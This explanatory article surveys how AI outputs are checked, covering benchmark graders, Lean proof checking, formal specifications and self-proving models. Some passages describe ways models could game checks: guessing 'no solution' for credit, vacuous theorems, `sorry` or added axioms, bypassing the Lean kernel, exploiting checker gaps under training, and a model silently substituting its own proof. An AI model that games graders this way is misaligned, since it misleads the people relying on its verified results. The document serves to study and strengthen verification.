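Pati and colleagues call the difference between the second and third columns the *witness gap*. Without tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly judged whether a solution exists 72.0% of the time, but the grader accepted only 18.5% of its answers. On 175 of the solvable instances, it submitted an object that broke at least one constraint. Pati and colleagues conclude that deciding whether a solution exists is easier than constructing one.

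Sonnet was right on about 220 of the 228 solvable instances but only 17 of the 101 unsolvable ones, so it seems to have answered "solvable" almost every time. Always answering "solvable" would have been right 69.3% of the time, so Sonnet's 72.0% accuracy is weak evidence that it could tell the two kinds apart. Scoring only the yes-or-no answers would have ranked Sonnet above Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though Gemini gave nearly three times as many acceptable answers.

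The gap also depends on how the models were set up. Sonnet ran without a budget for extended reasoning. Opus 4.7 had 8,000 tokens (word fragments) for it, and several other models ran at their highest reasoning setting. With tools, Sonnet's score rose to 70.5%, the largest gain of any model, and the average for the six leading models rose from 44% to 72%.

### Answers of "no solution"

The MathConstraint grader checks a submitted object against the constraints, but it checks an answer of "no solution" only against the solver's label, so a model can get credit for that answer by guessing. Always answering "no solution" would score 30.7%, and three of the 12 models scored lower than that without tools. Llama 3.3 70B scored 31.9% with tools, but 97 of its 105 accepted answers were just "no solution". It was right on 96% of the unsolvable instances and 4% of the solvable ones.

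The benchmark could instead require a refutation, such as a DRAT file, with every "no solution" answer. Always answering "no solution" would then score zero. If the models gave the same answers under this rule but included no refutations, GPT-5.5's total without tools would fall from 220 to 142, Grok's from 191 to 97, and gpt-oss-120b's from 130 to 34. These figures don't predict how the models would do under the new rule, because a model with tools could have a SAT solver log a proof.

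The requirement would change the test in other ways. A refutation applies to one particular formula, so the benchmark would have to supply the formula or check the model's translation. Supplying it would make the task easier, because the benchmark also tests whether the model can translate the question into constraints. Long refutations would have to be separate files, because the models could write at most 16,384 tokens.

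The proof format would also matter. An easier version of the benchmark, with 266 instances, includes 12 pigeonhole problems, and large pigeonhole problems would need a stronger proof system than resolution.

Proofs would also make the benchmark's "unsolvable" labels more trustworthy, since those labels now depend on the solver being correct. A stored solution already backs up each "solvable" label.

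### Valid solutions and best solutions

Many practical problems require the best solution, not just a valid one. For Golomb rulers, the best is the shortest. Four marks form six pairs, which need six different distances, so the longest distance must be at least 6. This proves that no four-mark Golomb ruler is shorter than 0, 1, 4, 6.

Five marks form ten pairs, so by the same argument a five-mark ruler must be at least 10 long. But the shortest one has length 11, for example 0, 1, 4, 9, 11. A grader can confirm that this ruler is valid by checking that its ten distances are all different. To confirm that it is the shortest, the grader also needs proof that no five-mark ruler of length 10 exists.

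A benchmark can avoid this difficulty by setting a target. In NPPC's version of the travelling salesman problem, the model must find a tour of all the cities no longer than a stated length. Any tour within that limit is a correct answer, even if a shorter one exists.

Graders can also compare the model's solution with a good one found by a program. *NP-ENGINE* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) does this for ten kinds of problem, with 100 instances of each. It reports two scores. The success rate is the share of answers that obey the constraints. The average ratio compares the quality of each answer with that of a solution from a heuristic, a search method that doesn't guarantee the best result. Invalid answers count as zero.

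The difference was greatest for the task of splitting a network into two equal halves while minimizing the number or total weight of the connections cut. OpenAI's o3 and the older GPT-4o both had success rates of 100%, but their average ratios were only 51.4% and 53.0%. Any equal split is valid, so these figures suggest that both models often submitted a split without finding a good one. DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode had a slightly lower success rate, 98%, but an average ratio of 77.1%. The two scores can therefore rank models differently. Over all tasks, o3 led DeepSeek on success rate, 91.5% to 88.8%, but trailed on average ratio, 76.9% to 79.9%. These results are from 2025, and stronger models have appeared since.

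A high ratio doesn't prove that a solution is the best possible. If the heuristic's best five-mark ruler had length 12, a model that also found one of length 12 would get a full score, even though 11 is possible.

### A grader that gives evidence for its verdicts

People often use a model to translate a problem into constraints and another program to solve them. Such a translation is hard to certify as correct because the original problem is in ordinary language. *ModelEquivBench* (Zhu and Xu, 2026) compares the translation with a reference version from an existing dataset. Its grader supplies evidence for its verdicts, so a reader can check them.

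The linear program from earlier maximises 3x + 2y subject to x + y ≤ 4, x + 3y ≤ 6, x ≤ 3, and x, y ≥ 0. If a model's translation leaves out x + 3y ≤ 6, the maximum is still 11, so a grader that compares only the maximum values would accept it. The point x = 0, y = 4 reveals the error because it satisfies all the constraints in the translation, but x + 3y is 12, which exceeds the reference's limit of 6.

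Now suppose the model keeps all the constraints and adds 2x + y ≤ 7. The translation differs from the reference but allows the same points, because the new constraint is the sum of x + y ≤ 4 and x ≤ 3. The multipliers 1, 0 and 1 for the three original constraints certify this.

ModelEquivBench reports separately on whether the two versions allow the same points, rank those points in the same order, and have equal best values, among other things. A second program rechecks the evidence using exact fractions. If the grader can't prove either answer, it reports "unknown". For instance, it reports "unknown" rather than "wrong" when it can't match the variables in the two versions, because there may be a match it didn't try.

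Zhu and Xu tested three models on 173 problems, each worded in two ways, with one attempt at each wording. The first row of the table counts translations that ran and that the grader could read.

| Result, out of 346 attempts | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran and could be read | 334 | 156 | 196 |
| Of these, proved to differ from the reference in at least one respect | 49 | 35 | 25 |
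| Of these, proved to have a different best value | 42 | 31 | 22 |

A test that checked only whether the program ran would have passed all the translations in the second row. Comparing best values could catch most of them, as the third row shows. Zhu and Xu found no translation that their value comparison wrongly accepted, so errors like the missing constraint in the example may be rare.

They also tried a method that compares the structure of the two versions. It rejected 25, 8 and 18 translations that provably allowed the same points as the reference. Some of those rejections could be right, because two versions can allow the same points but have different goals.

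The grader often couldn't reach a verdict. Even after matching the variables, it could determine whether the translation and the reference allowed the same points in only 114 of 277 cases for GPT-5.4, 45 of 130 for Sonnet and 87 of 164 for Qwen. Its verdicts also depend on the reference. If the reference leaves out a condition from the original question, the grader could produce a valid proof that a correct translation differs from the reference.

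### Formatting, length limits and tools

A grader can reject an answer for reasons unrelated to the mathematics. On MathConstraint without tools, 56 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 329 replies failed because the grader couldn't parse them. Kimi K2.6 hit the length limit on 163 questions and submitted an invalid object on only 23 solvable ones, so its score of 35.9% partly reflects the limit.

Developers can reduce such failures by letting models correct their formatting. In MathConstruct, models got feedback when an answer couldn't be parsed and could then try again, which raised o3-mini's accuracy by about 15 percentage points. The feedback didn't indicate whether the object was correct.

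Parsing rules can also change rankings. In the MathConstraint runs with tools, models were supposed to submit their answers through a special command. When they didn't, the grader searched their final text for an answer. GPT-5.5 gained 67 accepted answers this way, more than any other leading model. If the grader had rejected such answers from every model, GPT-5.5 would have dropped from first place to third, behind Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

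If a model finds a Golomb ruler by running a solver, the ruler is just as valid, but the score measures the model's ability to turn the question into working code rather than its unaided reasoning. Graders can't tell from the object how the model found it, so developers who want to test unaided reasoning have to control which tools are available. Pati and colleagues also blocked access to the benchmark's own software so that the models couldn't use the checker.

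Having solvers available didn't make the task trivial. About 60% of Sonnet's Python calls ran plain search loops without a solver. When Pati and colleagues cut the recorded runs off after four rounds instead of eight, Sonnet's score fell from 70.5% to 33.7%. The models hadn't been told about any limit, so they might have done better if they had planned for four rounds.

Tools didn't reduce the number of invalid objects GPT-5.5 submitted, which was 40 without tools and 44 with them, though it hit the length limit on only 10 questions with tools, down from 55. One possible reason for the invalid objects is that the model translated some questions into the wrong constraints, so the solver found solutions to those constraints instead of the original questions.

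### Program tests

Testing code written by a model resembles checking a certificate, because the model produces an object and a fixed procedure accepts or rejects it. The SWE-bench Verified benchmark, for example, gives models reports of real software bugs and runs tests on their changes to the code.

Such tests usually aren't sound, because they try only a few of the possible inputs. Suppose a function should remove the minus sign from a number, and the tests use the inputs 3 and −2. A function that returns 2 for every negative number passes both. To rule out all such errors, the developer would need a formal proof that the program meets its specification.

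Tests can also be incomplete or too strict. Suppose a task says only that a program should report an error when it receives a negative price. A test that expects the exact words "price must be positive" will reject a program that says "negative price not allowed", even though that program does what the task asked.

OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI chose these problems because models often failed to solve them, so the rate for the whole benchmark may be much lower. But even if all the other problems were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be affected. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark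 was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

For most software, the task description leaves details open, and the tests cover only some of what users want. A checker for Golomb rulers avoids both problems because the question fully defines a correct answer and the checker tests the whole definition.

### Problems nobody has solved

A checker can also grade answers to problems that nobody has solved yet. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has built two benchmarks on this principle. Its *FrontierMath* introduced a collection of research problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. The collection includes only problems whose solutions a program can verify, so nobody has to read a proof each time a model attempts a problem, as *About FrontierMath* explains.

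The second benchmark covers questions that call for a proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Bloom chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. Each problem is a conjecture written in the language of Lean, a proof assistant. The model has to prove or disprove it in Lean, which checks every step, so nobody needs to know in advance whether the conjecture is true.

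Epoch AI lets a model try each problem once, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, one of the first five models tested, solved two problems, or 3%. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, including those solved by people or outside the benchmark. All the solutions came after June 2026, the latest published training cutoff of any model tested. If the published cutoffs are right, no tested model could have memorised a solution. Models trained later might memorise solutions, so the benchmark will become less useful as a test of discovery, though Lean will check their proofs just as reliably.

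Epoch publishes the Lean proofs from its own runs, where available, together with the models' full transcripts. A mathematician can rerun the proof check without reading the transcript, but still has to decide whether the Lean statement matches what Erdős meant.

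## Machine-checked proofs and the meaning of the formal statement

Lean is a proof assistant and programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. Epoch AI uses it to grade attempts at Erdős's problems. Checkers for factors, rulers or logical formulas each handle one kind of question, but Lean's checker handles proofs about all of them. However, somebody has to write the question in Lean, and Lean can't check whether that formal statement matches the intended question.

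### How Lean checks a proof

The claim that 83 is a factor of 8,051 looks like this in Lean:

```lean
theorem factor : ∃ k : Nat, 83 * k = 8051 := ⟨97, rfl⟩
```

The part before `:=` names the theorem and gives the formal statement that 83 × k = 8,051 for some natural number k (a whole number from 0 upwards). The part after `:=` is the *proof term*, which serves as the certificate. It pairs the number 97 with `rfl`, which proves an equation whose two sides compute to the same value.

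The *kernel* is the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects proof terms. Every expression in Lean has a type, and a statement is a type whose members are its proofs. The kernel checks whether the proof term's type matches the statement. Here it confirms that 97 is a natural number, multiplies 83 by 97 and compares the result with 8,051. It would reject the term if 97 were replaced with 96.

A proof term can also cover infinitely many cases:

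```lean
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

This term applies a theorem from Lean's library to a and b. The kernel has already checked that theorem, so it only needs to check that the conclusion for a and b matches the new statement. If the term used `Nat.mul_comm` instead, the conclusion would be about a × b, and the kernel would reject the term.

People rarely write long proof terms by hand. They use *tactics*, commands such as `simp` and `omega` that search for a term. The kernel checks the resulting term even if a tactic has bugs or a language model chose the tactics.

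Even a very long proof term can take much less time to check than the proof took to find. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that OpenAI's agents worked for about 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow, and that producing the Lean version took another 17 hours, only part of which was spent on checking. Checking time isn't always proportional to length, because a short term such as `rfl` can require a huge calculation.

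### Gaps, axioms and kernel bugs

Lean lets authors leave gaps in unfinished proofs by writing `sorry`:

```lean
theorem wrong : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry
```

This compiles with a warning. The word `sorry` inserts an axiom (a statement accepted without proof) from which anything follows. The theorem does follow from that axiom, so the kernel correctly accepts it, but this acceptance is not evidence that the theorem is true until the user knows which axioms the proof relies on. The command `#print axioms wrong` lists them, including those used by earlier theorems the proof depends on.

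Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, therefore counts a Lean certificate as valid only if it passes two tests. The kernel must accept it, and the list of axioms must contain no `sorry` and nothing beyond three standard axioms and any assumptions declared openly. The three are:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: equivalent objects become equal once they are grouped into classes.
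- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.

Searching the file for `sorry` is not enough, because an author could write `axiom shortcut : 2 + 2 = 5` and use it to prove the false theorem. The list would show `shortcut`. Koomullil also avoids `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code, because it requires the user to trust Lean's compiler as well as the kernel.

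A bug in the kernel could let a false theorem through. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, describe such bugs as rare in decades of use. Users can reduce the risk further by exporting the proof terms and checking them with a separately written kernel, since a false proof would then have to exploit a flaw in both. A Lean file can also run programs while it compiles, and a dishonest prover might try to use this to record a theorem without sending it through the kernel. Rechecking the proof in a fresh run helps guard against this.

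### When the formal statement isn't the question

None of these precautions can detect a mistranslated question. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as in 10 = 3 + 7. Suppose a model translates "n is the sum of p and q" as "subtracting p and q from n leaves nothing":

```lean
theorem goldbach (n : Nat) (big : n > 2) (even : n % 2 = 0) :
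    ∃ p q : Nat, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ n - p - q = 0 := by
  obtain ⟨p, large, prime⟩ := Nat.exists_infinite_primes n
  exact ⟨p, p, prime, prime, by omega⟩
```

Natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean's subtraction stops at zero, and 2 − 3 is 0. For n = 10, the proof can therefore satisfy n − p − q = 0 by using 11 for both primes, because 10 − 11 is 0 and 0 − 11 is also 0. Any prime at least as large as n works, and one always exists because there are infinitely many primes. The kernel accepts the proof, which needs no unusual axioms, but the proof makes no progress on Goldbach's conjecture. It would have failed if the model had written n = p + q, or used integers, where 10 − 11 − 11 = −12.

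Contradictory hypotheses cause a similar problem. A theorem about two-digit numbers needs the hypotheses n ≥ 10 and n < 100. If the translator drops a zero and writes n < 10, no number satisfies both. Lean will then accept a proof that every such n is prime, and also a proof that no such n is prime.

Simple tests can catch both mistakes. A user can test the hypotheses by asking for one number that satisfies all of them, and test the conclusion by trying a case with a known answer. For example, 11 is not the sum of two primes, but the conclusion of the faulty Goldbach theorem holds for it with p = q = 11. The argument also works without assuming that n is even, which is suspicious in a proof about even numbers.

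If a trusted reference translation exists, a program can sometimes prove that a new one is equivalent to it or find a difference. According to Amrollahi and colleagues, the coding benchmark CLEVER requires such a match. ModelEquivBench, a study of optimisation problems, tested three models and proved that 13% to 22% of each model's readable translations differed from the reference in at least one respect. The true rates may be higher, because the grader often reached no verdict. A new research theorem usually has no reference, so a mathematician has to read the formal statement and every definition it uses.

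Another method translates the Lean text back into English and compares the result with the original. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen point out in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the back-translation may be unfaithful too. A model translating the faulty Goldbach theorem could easily write "n is the sum of two primes", because the formula was obviously meant to express that.

### When the written proof isn't the Lean proof

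Even if the formal statement is right, the Lean proof may differ from the one written in ordinary language. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with a small example. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem is that p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1, which is true. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof based on the factorisation

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²

and asked for the same argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 the right side is −1 while p(0) is 1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, so the theorem is true, but a reader who took this as confirmation of the written proof would be mistaken.

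This happens because of how people usually automate the translation. A model revises its Lean proof until the kernel accepts some proof of the formal statement. The process never compares that proof with the written argument, and if the written argument is wrong, any proof the kernel accepts must use a different one.

The same thing happened on a much larger scale with the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can, in a paper with accompanying Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues found that one estimate in the paper controls its output using four extra derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. For another estimate, concerning pressure, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues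 don't claim the paper's proof is wrong.

The mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether a flow can break down can rely on the Lean proof if its formal statement is right, but reusing the estimate with four derivatives in other work requires checking the paper's own argument.

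Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program ever stops. That rules out a translator that is always right, but leaves open how often a good translator will fail on ordinary papers.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. A family may include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so the release contains fewer than 722 separate discoveries. Most results used computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

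Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the manuscripts' main results have a Lean version. For these, Lean's kernel can confirm that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to check that the statement matches the manuscript, that the written proof is sound, and that the result is new. The other 58% or so have no machine check that the result is true, and OpenAI warned that some of them might have problems.

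OpenAI had been stricter two months earlier, in August, when it released solutions to ten older problems, all with Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) reports that the files contained no `sorry`. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that OpenAI helped to formalise the proofs and takes responsibility for their correctness.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error in the October release invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more to repair proofs, correct claims and clarify hypotheses. A kernel would catch a sign error like this if the Lean proof followed the written one step by step. A looser translation might silently repair it, as Astra did with the wrong factorisation.

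Outside mathematicians have checked only part of the release. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had been verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to the same article. OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group did not endorse the proofs and wants laboratories to supply formal ones whenever possible, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026).

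One of the best-known results in the release is a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. In late November, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times article, reported that the proof was still unverified. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result had simplified his own work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof.

### Proofs as well as tests for programs

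Formal proofs can also certify programs. Amrollahi and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks should require them in addition to tests, which cover only some inputs. Random tests easily miss a rare fault. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 passes 1,000 random tests about 90% of the time. Careful testers choose difficult inputs, but they have to think of them first. Java's standard binary search contained an overflow bug for nearly a decade because nobody had tested it on large enough lists.

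A formal specification describes what a program must do on every input, and a proof shows that the program does it. Amrollahi and colleagues give an example from SymPy, a Python mathematics library. One of its functions should generate *derangements*, reorderings of a list that leave no item in its original place. The faulty code compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself. For the list [1, 0], it accepted [1, 0] as a derangement because that differs from the sorted copy [0, 1] in both places. The two comparisons agree when the original list is sorted, and the project's tests missed the bug.

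The specification, one line of logic, requires any candidate that the function accepts to differ from the original list in every position. Lean can confirm that the corrected code satisfies this and that the list 1, 0 is a counterexample for the old code. But a function that rejected every candidate would also satisfy it. Amrollahi and colleagues accept this because they wrote the specification to catch one bug, not to describe everything the function should do.

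They wrote such specifications for six real bugs, and the median specification was 28 lines long. They picked the six for clarity from about 20 attempts, so the examples show that the method can work on real code but not how often it would work.

Another experiment tested whether models could prove their own programs correct. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 both received formal specifications from two benchmarks, Verina and an early version of VeriBench, and wrote a program for each specification. If a program passed its tests, the model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct, and then up to 50 to prove that it failed on some input.

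| Outcome | Opus 4.6, Verina | GPT-5.1, Verina | Opus 4.6, VeriBench | GPT-5.1, VeriBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed Lean's type check | 37 | 45 | 32 | 57 |
| Failed the tests | 10 | 8 | 61 | 52 |
| Passed the tests, no proof either way | 113 | 101 | 59 | 43 |
| Passed the tests, proved correct | 29 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Passed the tests, proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 189 | 189 | 153 | 153 |

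As the last row of outcomes shows, the experiment found no program that passed its tests and was then proved wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues concede that most of the unproved programs are probably correct, but argue that users have no proof of it. The low proof rates also partly reflect the set-up, which limited each reply to 4,096 tokens. Newer models have since written Lean proofs of research-level theorems.

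Amrollahi and colleagues want to keep tests, and they say that proofs for programs with many files, changing state or several simultaneous processes remain an open problem. They acknowledge that specifications take a lot of work to write, but argue that a benchmark's specifications can be written once and reused for every model.

### Writing the specification

In that experiment, the models received the specification. Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's *VeriBench* describes a current version of the benchmark, which gives an AI agent a Python program and asks it to write the specification too. The agent has to produce a Lean version of the program, tests, and theorems about what the program does. The 884 tasks range from simple addition to security software.

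Binary search shows what a good specification has to include. One theorem should state that if the program returns a position, the target is at that position. A program that always reported "not found" would satisfy this theorem, so a second must state that the program finds the target whenever the list is sorted and contains it.

Security properties are also easy to leave out. One VeriBench task has a function that copies data into a fixed-size space and fails if the data won't fit. Theorems that describe only the copied result would also hold for an unsafe version. The important theorem is that whenever the copy succeeds, the source is no longer than the destination.

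The table gives VeriBench's scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Coverage measures how well an agent's theorems match those in a reference file.

| System | Files that compile | Theorems without `sorry` | Coverage of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 1.000 | 0.237 | 0.102 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 1.000 | 0.114 | 0.098 |
| Baseline (Sonnet 4.6) | 0.310 | 0.282 | 0.105 |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | 0.206 | 0.043 | 0.156 |
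| Leanstral v2 | 0.292 | 0.065 | 0.058 |

The two Sonnet rows show that every file compiled with the coding agent Claude Code, compared with 31% in the baseline run, but coverage stayed at about 0.1. An agent can rerun Lean and fix its file until it compiles, but Lean reports no error when the agent leaves out a theorem.

The coverage scores are rough. A language model assigns them, and when Stanford Trustworthy AI Research compared a different model's scores with human scores, the correlation was about 0.61. The reference files also seem incomplete. The group says it checked the theorems in these files without `sorry`, but it also reports a remaining `sorry` rate of about 0.57.

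Its curators found that drafts often contained the same property under two names, or theorems that held for any program. Such vacuous theorems are also the main way a model could cheat in a proof-based benchmark, especially if it writes both the specification and the proof. Amrollahi and colleagues therefore want human experts to review each specification before the benchmark uses it. Reviewers may still disagree about whether a specification captures what was intended, but they can see exactly what it requires.

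### Certificates for text pipelines

Most answers in ordinary language have no complete formal specification. Koomullil proposes certifying the calculations around a language model instead. These certificates provide only *computational verification*, which shows that an output meets a stated specification, given the pipeline's inputs. They do not provide *semantic verification*, which would show that the output is correct about the world, for example that a diagnosis is right.

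One of Koomullil's examples is a medical system that splits a recommendation into separate claims and looks for evidence for each. It reports 95% support, but one claim is that a patient's kidney function is within the permitted range for a drug, and the drug's label contradicts this. Koomullil's certificate also counts contradictions and blocks the answer if their total weight exceeds a limit. Lean can prove that the system added up the weights correctly and applied the limit, but not that the label contradicts the claim, because another model makes that judgement. If that model wrongly marks the claim as supported, the certificate will still be valid.

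The Lean code lists such judgements as named assumptions, so a user can see what the guarantee depends on. Koomullil tested the method on questions from HotpotQA, a public benchmark, after adding contradictions. The method caught every contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the other answers. To catch every contradiction, a simpler method based on text similarity had to wrongly block at least 26.6% of the other answers. Koomullil had revised his hypotheses over earlier versions of this test, so the result needs independent confirmation.

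In another test, an AI agent proposed actions in a restricted file system, and Lean checked each action against safety conditions. This blocked 67% of the unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden commands, but the target was 95%. The checker applied the conditions as written, but they didn't cover every unsafe action. Koomullil could see from the record of missed actions which conditions needed to be extended.

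Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, found the same pattern in small case studies of mathematics, behaviour monitoring, medical diagnosis and program writing. Every verification failure that Yin catalogued came from the checker's input, not the checker itself. One checker had passed all 42 of its own test cases, but the model under test split the problem into the wrong parts and sent those to the checker. In another case, the checker never received the final answer. The sample is too small to show how common such failures are. Adding verification also didn't make answers more accurate in mathematics or program writing.

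Yin grades verification methods by where their standard of correctness comes from:

| Level | Source of the standard | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The model's own declaration | Nothing |
| L1 | Fixed rules taken from the question or code | A match with those rules |
| L2 | An independent source, such as a known answer or a measurement | The proposed answer is correct |
| L3 | A formal definition of one property | Also that nothing is missing, for that property |
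| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | The same across the domain |
| L5 | A standard for every property | Impossible without restrictions |

A single method can combine levels. Some tools use Lean to check the steps of a model's reasoning. Yin places these tools at L4 for their proofs but at L0 for their formal statements, because the model writes the statements itself.

The equation x² = 4 illustrates the difference between L2 and L3. If a model answers 2, the answer passes a substitution check, even though −2 is also a solution. Lean can check the stronger statement that an integer x satisfies x² = 4 exactly when x is 2 or −2, but somebody has to ask for that statement. In medicine, nobody can write an equivalent statement for a real patient, because no formal definition covers every condition the patient might have.

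## Training models to supply certificates

A model can answer a question correctly but fail to produce a certificate that the checker accepts. Developers can train it to do both. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls a model *self-proving* if it usually gives a correct answer and proves it to a fixed checker. The paper appeared as a preprint in May 2024, and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published it in 2025 under another title.

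### Verifiability and soundness

The central measure is *verifiability*, the probability that the checker accepts the model's answer and proof. The proof may be a single certificate or a series of replies in an interactive proof. The probability is over a random question from a chosen collection and any random choices the model and checker make. A model with verifiability of at least β is β-self-proving.

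Verifiability is therefore an average over questions, whereas soundness holds for each one. If a checker has soundness error s, it accepts any wrong answer to any question with probability at most s, whatever the prover does. If a developer trains a model on numbers up to 10,000 and a user asks about numbers with 50 digits, verifiability could fall to almost zero because the model has never seen such questions, but the checker would still accept a wrong answer with probability at most s.

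High verifiability also implies high correctness. An accepted answer is either correct or wrong, so

β ≤ Pr[accepted and correct] + Pr[accepted and wrong] ≤ Pr[correct] + s.

The model's answers are therefore correct with probability at least β − s. If the checker accepts 96% of answers and has a soundness error of 1%, at least 95% of the answers are correct. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a high acceptance rate, since a model could answer every question correctly and never supply a proof.

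### Transcript Learning

Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. *Transcript Learning* uses examples of proofs that the checker accepts. For greatest common divisors, it works like this:

1. Draw a question, such as the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462.
2. Run an honest prover, here the extended version of Euclid's algorithm, to get the answer 21 and the certificate −3 and 7.
3. Compute the probability that the model would write each token of this answer and certificate, given the tokens before it.
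4. Adjust the model's parameters to make those tokens more likely, then repeat with a new question.

In an interactive proof, the example also contains the verifier's questions, but the model learns to predict only the prover's replies.

This method rewards agreement with the stored example, which is a stricter requirement than acceptance. The coefficients 19 and −44 also certify 21, but step 4 counts them as a mismatch. Raising the probability of agreement therefore raises a lower bound on verifiability.

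If an efficient honest prover exists, the developer can run it to produce training examples. Otherwise, the developer may be able to start with a certificate and work backwards to the question. Pratt's certificates depend on the factors of the number just below the prime, so a developer can choose those factors first, multiply them, add 1 and keep the result if it is prime. For example, 2 × 3 × 5 + 1 gives 31, which goes into the training set, while 2 × 7 + 1 gives 15, which is left out because it isn't prime. Amit and colleagues warn that questions made this way reflect how the generator works, so the model may learn patterns of the construction instead of a general method.

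Transcript Learning provably succeeds under simplifying assumptions, one of which is false for neural networks in general. The bound on the number of examples it needs grows with the square of the number of tokens the prover sends, so halving the length of the proofs cuts the bound to a quarter if everything else stays the same.

### Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback

The other method, *Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback* or RLVF, needs no example proofs. The model learns from its own attempts:

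1. Draw a question.
2. Let the model write an answer and a certificate. In an interactive proof, a program also plays the verifier and asks its questions.
3. Run the checker.
4. If the checker accepts, adjust the parameters to make everything the model wrote more likely. If it rejects, change nothing.

Here the pair 19 and −44 earns the same reward as the pair −3 and 7. Amit and colleagues prove that the average adjustment follows the gradient of verifiability, which is the direction in which verifiability rises fastest.

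With RLVF, the model learns nothing from failed attempts, so it must already succeed fairly often. If it produced an acceptable proof once in a million attempts, almost all the computation would be wasted. Amit and colleagues therefore suggest using Transcript Learning first and then RLVF.

A model trained this way may also learn to exploit gaps in the checker. The paper's rule for greatest common divisors, as written, doesn't require a positive answer, so it is sound only if something else rules out negative answers such as −21.

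### The greatest-common-divisor experiment

Amit and colleagues tested both methods on a small GPT-style model with 6.3 million parameters, trained from scratch. The inputs were pairs of numbers from 1 to 10,000, with small numbers drawn more often than large ones. They wrote the numbers in base 210 because earlier work had found that models learn this task better when the base has many prime factors. They tested on 1,000 pairs that were not in the training data.

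| Training method | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | No proofs |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with annotated steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain Transcript Learning, the checker rejected 39.7% of the answers, although only 1.2% were wrong. Nearly all the rejected answers were therefore correct but came with bad coefficients. A user who discards rejected answers would lose more than a third of the correct ones.

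RLVF recovered some of these, but slowly. The run took four million training steps and more than a month on one graphics processor, compared with about 75 minutes for each run that tested annotated steps. The paper's text reports that RLVF raised the figure from 40% to 79.3%, but a graph caption gives the starting point as 48%.

Training on annotated steps helped most. Each training example includes the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm before the certificate. For 46 and 39, the algorithm takes five divisions to reach the answer 1, with the coefficients −11 and 13. With a cutoff of three, the example shows the first three steps and then the coefficients. The trained model also writes such steps, which are a reasoning trace. A simple program removes them before the certificate goes to the checker, so a mistake in them can't make the checker accept a wrong answer.

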